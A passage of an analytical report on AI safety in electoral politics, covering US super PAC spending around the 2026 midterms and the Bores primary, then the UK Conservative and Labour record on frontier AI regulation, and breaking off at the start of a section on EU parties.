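As an invented example, suppose that campaigning on AI safety raises a candidate's chance of being attacked by 5 percentage points, and that an attack would take 4 points off the candidate's margin. The expected loss is 0.2 points, less than the 0.39 points a Democrat would gain from a 13-point lead among the 3 percent of voters who put AI first. A candidate who cared only about the average outcome would therefore campaign on AI safety. But politicians have good reason to care about the worst case too, since losing 4 points could end a career and an extra 0.39 points rarely decides a race.

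The formula also suggests two ways to weaken a deterrent. An attack does less damage if someone else pays for ads defending the candidate. Because a group can afford only so many attacks, each politician's risk also falls as more of them speak up.

### The model: Fairshake

Crypto companies and investors set up the super PAC Fairshake for the 2024 elections. Early that year it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for the Senate in California. The ads accused her of misleading voters about corporate donations and didn't mention crypto, which she had said little about. She came third in the primary, behind a Republican and Adam Schiff, who later wrote the MONITOR Act. Porter was already trailing in the polls and might well have lost anyway.

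Fairshake's bigger target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had long criticized crypto. Gallagher puts its spending against him at $40 million. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so the state's Republican lean alone could explain the result. But Brian Armstrong, a major Fairshake donor who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career," according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*.

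In 2025, 18 Senate Democrats helped pass the GENIUS Act, a law the crypto industry liked. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Gallagher reports that almost all of these Democrats had benefited from multimillion-dollar spending by crypto super PACs. The PACs may have supported people who already agreed with them, but it is easy to see why AI investors wanted to copy the method.

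Fairshake looked much less formidable after 2026. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The roughly 92 percent success rate Fairshake gave an industry newsletter therefore comes mostly from its choice of races. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where they spent $30.8 million of their $48.5 million on the winning side.

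Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network opposed to strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It copied Fairshake closely. Gallagher notes that the two networks share a major donor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Josh Vlasto helps lead both.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. He was running for the House to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District, a wealthy and heavily Democratic part of Manhattan. On November 16, 2025, he learned that the group planned to spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million, as Bores recounted in *The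 Nation* the following June.

The super PAC's attack on Alex Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to win a vote in Congress for lighter regulation. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) noted that his main rival, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act. The technology critic Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous impact. According to Bores's campaign, quoted in the online post *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, the super PAC's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

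The attack ads mostly avoided AI safety, just as Fairshake's ads against Porter had avoided crypto. They criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that Democrats dislike for its role in immigration enforcement. Bores said he had quit over that work, and one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. A group can therefore punish a politician for supporting a popular policy without arguing against the policy.

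Other AI money then went to support Bores. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on February 19 that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him. It also reported that the Democratic arm of Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, was spending its first $450,000 to support him. By June, groups supporting Bores were far outspending the groups opposing him. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

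Estimates of total spending for and against Bores vary because they count different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two main networks' spending at $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which leaves about $13 million for Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the same figure for Public First, but Stan puts it at about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. That total includes other pro-regulation groups, such as You Can Push Back, which is funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.

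On June 23, 2026, Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 34, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The Information reported a gap of about 5,000 votes. Lasher had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Bores might have lost even if no one had attacked him.

Bores's allies argued that the attack had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The attack did make him nationally known. But his defenders spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and little-known candidates often start in single digits, so it's impossible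 to tell how much of his rise came from the backlash.

Bores warned early on that the spending would scare other lawmakers away from regulating AI. His campaign later said that Leading the Future's attempt to make an example of him had backfired because the fight drew attention to AI regulation. He called regulating AI "the fight of our time" in his concession speech.

The fight may have drawn more attention to AI regulation than to AI risk. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the two big AI companies on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment," all of which are concerns of the AI backlash.

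### The groups and their results in November

Four networks did most of the AI spending that drew attention in the general election. The results in the table come mainly from Gage.

| Network | Main funders | Examples of spending | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | $8.1 million against Bores, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost its three competitive bets on Republicans, won safe seats and one Florida race |
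| Public First | Anthropic (through a nonprofit), its chief executive Dario Amodei, its researchers, other nonprofits | About $13 million for Bores, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | $4 million in ads against four House Republicans | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, two unions of teachers and professors | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina | All five targets lost |

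In the 2026 elections, Public First, Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance and their allies, which want more regulation, spent $44.4 million, while groups that want light regulation, mostly Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million, by Gage's count. However, Leading the Future alone had raised $140 million by the spring, according to the Financial Times. In 2024, Fairshake's targets had no comparable group to defend them.

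News reports have given several much larger totals for the election, which measure different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs (Gage) |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats (White's tracker, via Stan) |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs together (White) |
| More than $300 million | Money that pro-industry AI groups had raised by the spring (Financial Times) |
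| More than $520 million | AI and crypto money for political influence (Gallagher) |

The first two totals differ by less than 10 percent, probably because the trackers include slightly different groups. White puts crypto spending at $170 million, and adding the $79 million for AI gives almost exactly $250 million. The two largest totals appear to include money that groups raised but never spent on federal races. The best estimate is therefore that AI groups spent $70 million to $80 million on the congressional elections.

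Most of that money went to primaries. According to Sledge, the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By contrast, White reports in *Election results* that $92.4 million of the $112 million that AI and crypto super PACs spent on the general election went to competitive races. But most of that $92.4 million was crypto money, much of it spent in Ohio against Brown.

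### Safe seats, contested seats and the wave

A super PAC's win rate means little if it mostly backs candidates who would have won anyway. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That spending may still give the group access to grateful incumbents, but it doesn't show that the group can decide elections.

Leading the Future did badly in contested races. Its largest bet was on Graham, who lost her South Carolina Senate seat. It also supported Aaron Flint in Montana and Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Counting Buckhout's loss against the group is slightly unfair, because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists its $509,000 as help in her primary, which she won. Another pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and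 Kansas, and all four lost.

The populist groups' record looks much better. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance are often credited with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten politicians. Nine were Republicans, who might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that the ads were responsible.

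Party explains the results better than money does. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in notable general elections. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First backed candidates from both parties in the same election and got opposite results, which would be surprising if its spending had mattered much. In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

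The election therefore made the threat against politicians who support AI safety less credible, though it didn't show that supporting AI safety wins votes. Politicians who feared Leading the Future because Fairshake seemed to have unseated Brown could now see that Brown was back in the Senate and Graham was out.

### Whether anyone was deterred

A candidate who decides to keep quiet about AI leaves no record of the decision, so the best available evidence comes from politicians' own accounts, changes to bills, and people who spoke up despite having reason to be afraid.

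The accounts do suggest that some Democrats were afraid. In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times reported that top party consultants had advised candidates not to antagonize the pro-industry groups, even though Democrats' internal polls showed wide support for tougher rules. People close to four campaigns confirmed the warnings. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for candidates around the country, said AI money was having a chilling effect on both parties. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group, said "it is going to be easier to say nothing" because few candidates saw enough benefit in the issue to risk $20 million in attacks.

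This is the strongest evidence of deterrence, but none of these people named a candidate who had dropped the issue. Consultants also had a simpler reason to recommend other subjects, which is that voters care more about them. Rogelberg cites research by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after rising more than any other issue. A candidate with one minute of airtime would probably spend it on the cost of living even if Leading the Future did not exist. Jacquez's explanation combines deterrence with low voter interest, since a small risk is enough to put someone off an issue that offers little reward.

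The RAISE Act is the closest example of a bill changing under pressure. Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025, a few weeks after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. Brown and colleagues report that the group opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one. However, companies had also been lobbying the governor directly, and legislators often weaken bills to win a governor's signature. The timing is consistent with deterrence but doesn't show that deterrence changed the law.

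Later events mostly suggest that super PAC money has not deterred politicians from regulating AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which is stricter than New York's because it requires audits, 13 days after Bores lost. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he campaigned against AI super PAC money, won his race for the State Senate in June and planned to keep working on AI. Politicians rushed to call for legislation after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, even though Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. By November Representative Lori Trahan had removed the limits on stronger state laws from the FRONTIER Act, although the group's main demand was a single national rulebook.

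Any deterrent was therefore too weak to stop politicians from supporting AI safety once it was in the news, but it may still discourage them from leading on it. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group represents technology companies, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future's message was that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and faced no comparable attack from the industry. A cautious legislator could conclude that voting for such a bill is safe but leading the campaign for it is risky.

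That would do little harm to a bill that already had enough votes, but it would make a signature issue much harder to create. A party can't become known for AI risk unless some of its politicians keep talking about it, and those politicians would be the natural targets. But the politicians who lead can also expect the most help. By Rogelberg's figures, spending in support of Bores exceeded spending against him by $11 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won his House race with Public First's support.

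The industry's groups seem to have become cautious too. Sledge found that they cut their spending sharply after the primaries and avoided most contested races, which observers attributed to public anger over data centers and job losses. After Bores's defeat, Vlasto did not celebrate the result and promised to support candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." A group that has to present itself as favoring guardrails will find it hard to openly punish politicians for proposing them.

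A better test would compare what candidates said about AI before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores. If the group deterred candidates, those in races where an attack could matter should have cut back on talking about AI more than those in safe seats. The comparison would have to stop before September 2026, because the news that month gave all candidates a reason to talk about AI.

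### Two parties or one

The groups that support regulation disagree about what their money should achieve. Public First wants both parties to adopt the issue, so it has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance follow the populist plan of making AI money a political liability and turning Democrats against the industry.

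Public First's approach suits the Senate, where a law needs Republican votes even after the Democratic landslide. If every AI safety group worked only for Democrats, Republicans would have less reason to listen to them and more reason to accept the industry's help. The environment became a partisan issue in much the same way.

The November results were discouraging for that approach, because the network will have fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect. But most Republicans in close races lost, so the results don't show that voters rejected candidates for caring about AI safety. The same strategy would probably have worked better for Public First in a good year for Republicans. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, the main exception, was an incumbent in a conservative state.

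The populists' approach makes it easier to build a reputation, because voters don't need to know anything about model audits to understand that one party takes the AI companies' money and the other refuses it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has pledged to take no money from AI interests, and the Financial Times quotes her warning that Democrats who take it "will lose authority and trust." If enough voters reacted that way, an attack by Leading the Future could help its target, and the deterrent would stop working.

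But a rule against all AI money would hurt Democrats more than Republicans. According to Gallagher, 61 percent of AI spending in this election cycle favored Democrats, while 62 percent of crypto spending favored Republicans. Candidates can't legally stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf, but they can ask it not to. A candidate in Bores's position who did so would have had to face $8 million in attacks mostly alone. Guardrails Alliance avoids part of this problem by raising money from AI workers and unions rather than companies, though its spending was much smaller.

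Neither Public First's strategy nor the populists' is designed to make voters associate one party with preventing a catastrophe. If Public First succeeded, the parties would probably share the credit for a law, while if the populists succeeded, Democrats would be known for opposing the power of AI companies.

### The objection to Anthropic's money

Anthropic's funding makes it easy to dismiss Public First as one company's weapon against another. Gage reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. White, quoted by Gallagher, calls Anthropic's effort "self-serving lobbying framed as principled advocacy" and argues that it is meant to shape rules in the company's favor. A testing requirement would cost a company that already tests its models thoroughly less than it would cost a careless rival. Anthropic could also use its influence to keep out stricter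 rules, and the weak federal bill it circulated in October gives some support to that suspicion.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, replied that the network doesn't depend on Anthropic. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed $20 million, and described the fight as one between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters. His reply has become weaker since June because Anthropic has now given $40 million, more than the $30 million he cited from other donors, although other donations may also have grown.

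Anthropic also barred Public First from spending its donation directly on elections, so Anthropic's $40 million should not be counted as campaign spending. But if Public First uses the donation to pay for staff and research, it can ask other donors to pay for ads. Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave separately to the super PACs, and Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million.

A better defense is that the policies should be judged on their merits. The Illinois audit requirement, for example, puts the cost on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so it is hard to see as a barrier against small competitors. The objection would be stronger if Public First backed Anthropic's bill over stricter ones such as the SAFE AI Act. That choice will be easier to observe once the new Congress takes up the bills.

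Even if Public First's motives are good, the objection does political damage. Bores's opponents called him a pawn of Anthropic for months, and he had to spend time answering them. A party that ran on AI risk in 2028 with the same network's help could expect the same attack from Republicans, who already suspect AI companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit.

### Plans for 2028

All sides have said they will continue. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for two campaigns the size of the one against Bores, and a few of its donors could double that with a single round of donations. The group described its work as "a multi-cycle effort" in a statement Gage quotes. Its donors may be harder to persuade next time, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Carson said Public First had shown its power,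 and Guardrails Alliance still aims to make AI money a political liability.

Kovacevich doubts that there will soon be another fight like the one in Manhattan. If there is, the presidential primaries are a likely place for it. In the general election, $20 million would make little difference, because each nominee's campaign and its allies can spend more than $1 billion. In a crowded primary, the same money could buy a lot of advertising in the small states that usually vote first, and voters couldn't use party labels to choose among the candidates.

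A Democrat who runs for the nomination on AI risk would therefore be more exposed to attack than the eventual nominee. The danger would be smaller if several contenders took similar positions, because Leading the Future would have to divide its money among them or pick one to attack. After the Bores race, it would also have to consider that its attacks might make that candidate better known.

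## The UK Conservative government's AI safety agenda and the 2024 election

British politicians have much less to fear from industry money than American ones. The law limits what parties and outside groups may spend on an election and bans paid political ads on television and radio, so nobody could easily do to a British member of Parliament (MP) what Leading the Future did to Bores. In 2023, three years before the American midterms, Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could lead to human extinction, hosted the first global summit on AI safety and founded a public institute to test frontier AI. The Conservatives barely mentioned any of this in their campaign for the general election of July 4, 2024.

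### How the government changed course in 2023

In early 2023, the UK government's AI policy focused on growth. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published on March 29, set out plans for existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, with no new regulator or law. In *Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, science and technology secretary Donelan (2023) told the House of Commons that AI was one of five "technologies of tomorrow" that would bring growth and better jobs. The white paper mentioned existential risk only as an example of an unlikely danger for officials to monitor.

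Researchers and investors were already more worried than that. A week earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and thousands of people soon signed it. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth used an essay in the *Financial Times* to ask companies to slow the race toward "God-like AI". The government announced £100 million that month for a Foundation Model Taskforce, at first mainly to build up Britain's own AI capacity. On May 24 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks they discussed.

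In early June, while in Washington, Sunak announced the summit. A few days later, his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) still began with the ambition to make Britain the best country in the world for technology businesses. But he also wanted it to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and he said the leading labs had agreed to give British researchers early access to their models. Within a week the government had put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

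Sunak gave his warning about extinction on October 26 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said the easy speech would have been about AI's opportunities. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording came almost directly from a statement that AI researchers and executives had signed in May. In the Conservative-leaning *Spectator*, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) jokingly suggested the nickname "Dr Doom".

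Sunak didn't want to legislate, though. He told reporters that Britain "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate" and that it was hard to regulate something without fully understanding it, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. His answer was the new institute, which would study the models before anyone wrote rules for them.

Representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Royal Society (2023) called it a foundational document for a shared global effort. The declaration was not binding, and the companies' agreement to let governments test new models was also voluntary.

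The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, the UK government described the institute as the first government-backed organization of its kind and accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood. Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, on May 21 and 22, 2024. Sunak called the election on the summit's second day.

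### Who wanted it

Most of the people who pressed for the change worked in or near the industry. Besides Hogarth and the company heads, they included Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, and Henry de Zoete, a former Conservative aide who became his AI adviser. Sunak had studied at Stanford University and was more at ease with technology executives than most British politicians. In 2025, after leaving office, he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

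There is no sign that Conservative voters asked for the government's AI safety agenda. Sunak's five public pledges of January 2023, which reflected what the party thought its voters wanted, covered inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. No group of Conservative MPs threatened to rebel over AI, and no small party was taking Conservative votes over it, as UKIP had over Europe.

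This is hard to fit into Bawn and colleagues' theory that parties take up what their organized groups demand. The people asking had expertise and access to the prime minister, but no votes or local organizations to offer him. Strom's idea that some politicians seek policy for its own sake fits better. Sunak also had the more ordinary aims of giving Britain influence after it left the EU and attracting AI companies to London. These aims suggest that his audience was foreign leaders and executives.

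### The 2024 manifestos

British parties publish their programs, called manifestos, a few weeks before an election. A manifesto matters more than an American party platform because a party that wins a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass what it promised.

| Party | What its manifesto offered on AI | Binding rules for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, credit for "leading global work on AI safety" | No |
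| Labour | "Binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" | Yes |
| Liberal Democrats | A "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" | Not specifically |
| Greens | A precautionary approach in line with Europe's, with protection for workers and artists | Not specifically |
| Reform UK | Nothing explicit | No |

The Conservative manifesto presented AI mainly as a source of growth. Payment Expert's *Conservative manifesto* (2024) quotes the party's comparison of AI to the steam engine and electricity, which leads into the line about safety. AI featured heavily in the manifesto, according to Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024). But the Conservative Party's *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* (2024) gave AI no chapter of its own, and opened with the economy, taxes and pensions, families, and welfare.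 It did not mention that the party's leader had warned of extinction from AI eight months earlier.

Labour made the only promise aimed directly at frontier developers, as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported. The promise took up half a sentence about a quarter of the way through the manifesto, and the other half promised to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. None of the six "first steps" on Labour's pledge cards concerned AI.

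The University of York's comparison of the parties quoted the Liberal Democrats' framework, which would have applied across the economy and emphasised privacy, bias and certainty for investors. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, didn't mention AI, according to the Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. None of the five parties named extinction or loss of control. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, published on the political science blog The Loop, recommended the Conservatives to readers who wanted "more unfettered innovation", a different emphasis from Sunak's speech at the Royal Society.

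### A campaign about other things

Sunak and the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, debated on television on June 4 and June 26. They argued mostly about tax, living costs, the health service and immigration, and AI was not a main subject on either night. In polls, voters most often chose the economy, health and immigration as the most important issues, though YouGov's regular list of options didn't include AI.

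Labour won 411 of the 650 seats with 34 percent of the vote. The Conservatives won 121, the fewest in their history, with 24 percent. Reform UK won five seats with 14 percent, the Liberal Democrats won 72 seats, and the Greens won four. Many voters blamed the Conservatives, who had been in power for 14 years, for high mortgage rates, long hospital waiting lists and a succession of scandals, and nobody has suggested that AI changed the result in any seat.

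### What happened to Labour's promise

Before the election, Labour's science spokesman, Peter Kyle, wanted companies to report when they planned to train models above a certain capability, and to test those models under independent oversight. Transformer reported after Labour's victory that Kyle had also promised to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis and to make frontier labs release their safety data. With a majority of more than 170, Labour could have passed all of this within a year.

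In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it intended to legislate on the most powerful AI models. But Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* found no detail on the requirements, and no bill followed. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than questions such as bias. By that summer ministers had put off any AI bill for at least another year, partly because of a dispute over whether AI companies could train their models on copyrighted work.

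Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has talked about AI risk more than Starmer did. At Labour's autumn conference, he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the same conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, since developers who copy unlicensed work risk a lawsuit but don't break any ban on training.

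On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. Its leaders believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Henry de Zoete, now the institute's director, was one of the two people who signed the letter. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

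Burnham wants governments to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defenses. Domestic legislation would follow an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

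Six days after Burnham's warning, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a domestic law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not be legally required. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, the reasoning was that the leading companies are American, and if Britain alone regulated them, it might lose access to their best models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access, which depends on the companies' goodwill.

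The fear is reasonable for an institute that works by invitation, but it is a weaker argument than Reynolds suggested. Californians can still use the models despite their state's frontier law, although a company can leave Britain more easily than its home state. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee published a report on AI safety in November, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government may partly agree with him. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Downing Street's November 30 summary of the bill omitted those powers.

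Labour's record gives reason to doubt the first of the five tests, the party program. Labour had made a specific, binding promise on frontier AI and had a huge majority, but 29 months later it had not introduced the bill. American Democrats would find it far harder to pass a law, so a similar promise in their 2028 platform would give voters little indication of what the party meant to do.

### ControlAI and the backbenchers

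ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has put the most persistent pressure on Parliament. Its staff brief MPs and members of the House of Lords individually, then ask them to sign a public statement. By the end of 2025, more than 100 politicians in Britain's parliaments had signed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

In September 2026 the group moved from calling for regulation to calling for a ban. On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later ControlAI published a letter supporting it from more than 70 MPs and Lords. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signers came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National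 Party, and that 15 were former ministers. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives an ordinary MP ten minutes to propose a law, and such bills rarely pass without ministers' help.

The seventy signers make up about one in twenty of the people entitled to sit in Parliament, and many of them don't face voters. Of the five Stan names besides Sobel, only John McDonnell of Labour is an MP. The others sit in the unelected House of Lords. Stan may have just picked famous names, but the House of Lords suits this kind of campaign because its members can take up an unfamiliar cause without worrying about whether it wins votes.

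ControlAI has shown that MPs will support strong action when someone explains the danger to them in person. But its method doesn't give any party an advantage, because the MPs who sign on come from several parties, as do the sponsors of the bipartisan bills in Congress.

### Where the parties stand now

The Conservatives have moved furthest from Sunak's agenda. Kemi Badenoch, who succeeded him as leader, warned in July 2026 that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain regulates too much (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). Some Conservatives signed ControlAI's letter, but only as individuals. The Liberal Democrats still favor regulation but have given more attention to consumer technology, calling in November for limits on the sale of smart glasses. Neither the Greens nor Reform UK has made catastrophic risk a campaign theme. The parties' differences on AI were still unclear when PoliticsHome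 published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) on December 4.

Labour may have the most to gain from taking up the issue. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that keeping Labour's 2024 promise would be good politics as well as good policy, because the dangers are no longer hypothetical. The polling in *UK Compass* partly supports this. Voters who are leaving Labour tend to be more worried about AI, and they go to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform UK if they don't. But their worries are mostly those of the AI backlash. In the same research, 74 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 59 percent worried about its effect on mental well-being.

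Labour commentators doubt that the subject interests ordinary voters. *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* (Coleman, 2026) supported a stronger policy but didn't think Burnham's constituents were very worried about access to Anthropic's latest model. Burnham has raised AI risk in a conference speech and before Parliament, so he is closer to passing the second test than Sunak was during the 2024 campaign, though he has directed most of his remarks on it at other governments.

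### Why the Conservatives kept quiet

The simplest explanation for the Conservatives' silence on AI is that few voters saw it as a priority, and this fits the other parties too. Labour, which had made the stronger promise on AI and led the polls by about 20 points, didn't campaign on it either. Few strategists would have spent a day of a six-week campaign on frontier models when voters were worried about mortgages and hospital appointments.

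Sunak's personal interest explains why the agenda existed, but not why the Conservatives were silent about it during the campaign. A British party leader has the final say over the manifesto and the campaign, so he could have featured AI if he had thought it would help. His role better explains why the party dropped the subject after he resigned. Nobody with power in the party then had a reason to keep raising it, and Badenoch suffered no visible political damage for dropping it.

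Agreement between the parties also made AI risk less useful in a campaign. Labour supported the AI Safety Institute, so the Conservatives couldn't claim that a Labour government would endanger it. The one clear disagreement was over binding rules, and Labour proposed more of them. Any Conservative ad about the danger would have led journalists to ask why the government had left the companies to police themselves, and it would have been hard to explain in a short television answer why there was no rush to regulate a technology that could end humanity.

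The Conservatives were also losing badly for other reasons, but this only weakly explains their silence on AI risk, because Hobolt and De Vries found that losing parties are the most likely to gamble on a new issue. The Conservatives did so in the first days of the campaign, when Sunak proposed compulsory national service for 18-year-olds, an idea that had barely featured in politics for decades. The policy was meant to appeal to older voters tempted by Reform UK. AI risk had no similar group of voters behind it, which, along with the awkward comparison with Labour, probably explains most of the silence.

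No party campaigned on AI risk, so nobody knows how such a campaign would have gone. The Conservative case shows that a head of government can put money and diplomacy into AI risk when hardly any voters are asking for it, and that the resulting institution can survive a change of party. A US president could do much the same through federal agencies, so action from the White House after 2028 wouldn't mean that a party had campaigned for it. Egan found that a reputation for handling an issue comes mostly from effort, and Sunak had made more effort on AI risk than any other national leader. Yet his party seems to have gained no reputation for it, perhaps because seven months of summits and speeches were too brief and too remote from voters.

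British voters in 2024 had also not yet heard of AI agents hacking companies, or of an attack on their welfare ministry that Burnham says was carried out with AI tools. Their indifference to AI risk in 2024 is poor evidence of how they will vote at the next general election, due by August 2029.

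## Parties in the European Union

No large party in continental Europe appears to have made AI risk a main campaign theme, even though the EU has a binding law on frontier AI and most EU countries use proportional representation. Under that system, a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes, so a new issue should reach parliament more easily than in Britain and the United States, where electing one lawmaker per district leaves little room for new parties.

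### What a few percent can win

In the United States, probably fewer than 3 percent of voters would decide their vote on AI risk. Suppose 3 percent of voters in several countries backed a new party founded on the issue.

| Country | Share of the vote normally needed for seats | Seats for a party with 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
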